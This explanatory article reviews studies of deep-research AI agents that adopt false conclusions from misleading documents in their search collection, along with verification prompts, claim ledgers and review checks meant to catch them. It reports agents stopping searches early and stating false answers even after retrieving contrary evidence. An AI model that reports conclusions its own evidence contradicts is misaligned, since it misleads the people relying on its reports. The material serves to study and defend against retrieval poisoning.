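A simple model from the same study shows how early stopping causes errors. Suppose that an agent needs m more searches to refute a false answer, and before each one it stops with probability s. It will adopt the false answer with probability

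1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

An agent with a 20 percent chance of stopping before each of three searches has a 49 percent chance of stopping before it completes all three. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit. But stopping early is only part of the explanation. In two of the three trajectories examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after it had already retrieved evidence against it.

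### A verification prompt and a final review

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. For the first, they prompted the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified and to rely on an important claim only if a primary source or independent sources supported it. The second was a review of the finished report, in which another agent using the same model searched for evidence on each important claim, then kept, corrected, qualified or removed the claim.

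| Defence | Reports adopting the conclusion, range across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim review | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Even in the best result, 15 percent of reports still contained the false conclusion. With Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models, using both defences was worse than using either alone: 62 percent of reports contained the false conclusion, compared with 57 percent with only the prompt and 58 percent with only the review. The reviewer searched the same collection as the original agent, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as support. The researchers measured only false conclusions, so the test can't show how many true statements the defences removed.

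In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 correct answers out of 100. Two more specific prompts, which told the agent to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. But the researchers wrote those prompts knowing what kind of false document the agent would encounter, which a developer usually won't know.

### Where to check and what it costs

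Before its first search, the agent can list every restriction in the request and compare the list with its plan. It can then check the draft against the same list. This takes less compute than other checks because it needs a few model calls and no searches. It addresses ignored restrictions, which were common in four of the five systems with planning data.

The next place to check is where another step first relies on a finding. Wang and colleagues' auditing method, DRIFT, keeps a ledger of the claims in a finished run. For each claim, it records where the agent introduced it, which later steps used it and whether the evidence is direct, weak, missing or conflicting. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT correctly identified the first harmful stretch in 24.1 percent of runs, compared with 11.3 percent when the model read the whole run without DRIFT. Because the first error is hard to find afterwards,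 it makes sense to keep such a ledger while the agent works.

Several newer systems do something similar. According to *PANINI-DR* (2026), Omni-Decision records what evidence the agent still needs and a critic's judgements, and uses both to choose the next action. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) checks each subtask's result as well as the final answer when it creates training examples for an agent.

These checks work better when the questions are narrow. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), a checker that did not break its work into small questions tended to redo the whole task and could repeat the original agent's mistakes. For the costume history, "Did the Academy disqualify this designer?" is a better check than "Is this history correct?"

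The resources needed for checking during a run are uncertain. In *interwhen* (2026), agents that were checked as they worked used between 97 and 132 percent as many tokens as unchecked agents. Token use could fall because feedback sometimes stopped unproductive reasoning. But these were not research agents, and many of the checks compared their behaviour with a policy. Checking a finding against new web pages would also require searches.

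The timing results suggest adding another check just before writing, especially for claims that appeared only in the last search. The agent should reopen the original passages behind its main conclusions and search at least once more for evidence against each late claim. This takes at least one extra search per late claim, plus the tokens to reread the passages. Zhu and colleagues did not test a check at this point, but GPT-5.4 gave 91 correct answers when its prompt contained all the records, which suggests that rereading the evidence could help.

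Reviewing the whole finished report takes the most computation of any option. Huang and colleagues' checker can run two rounds of five searches and keep up to 40 sources for a single check. At that limit, checking 50 statements one at a time would take 500 searches, plus the tokens to read the sources. A developer can reduce the computation by reviewing only the statements the conclusion depends on. The reviewer should also look for sources the original agent did not use, since searching the same collection can return the same false document.
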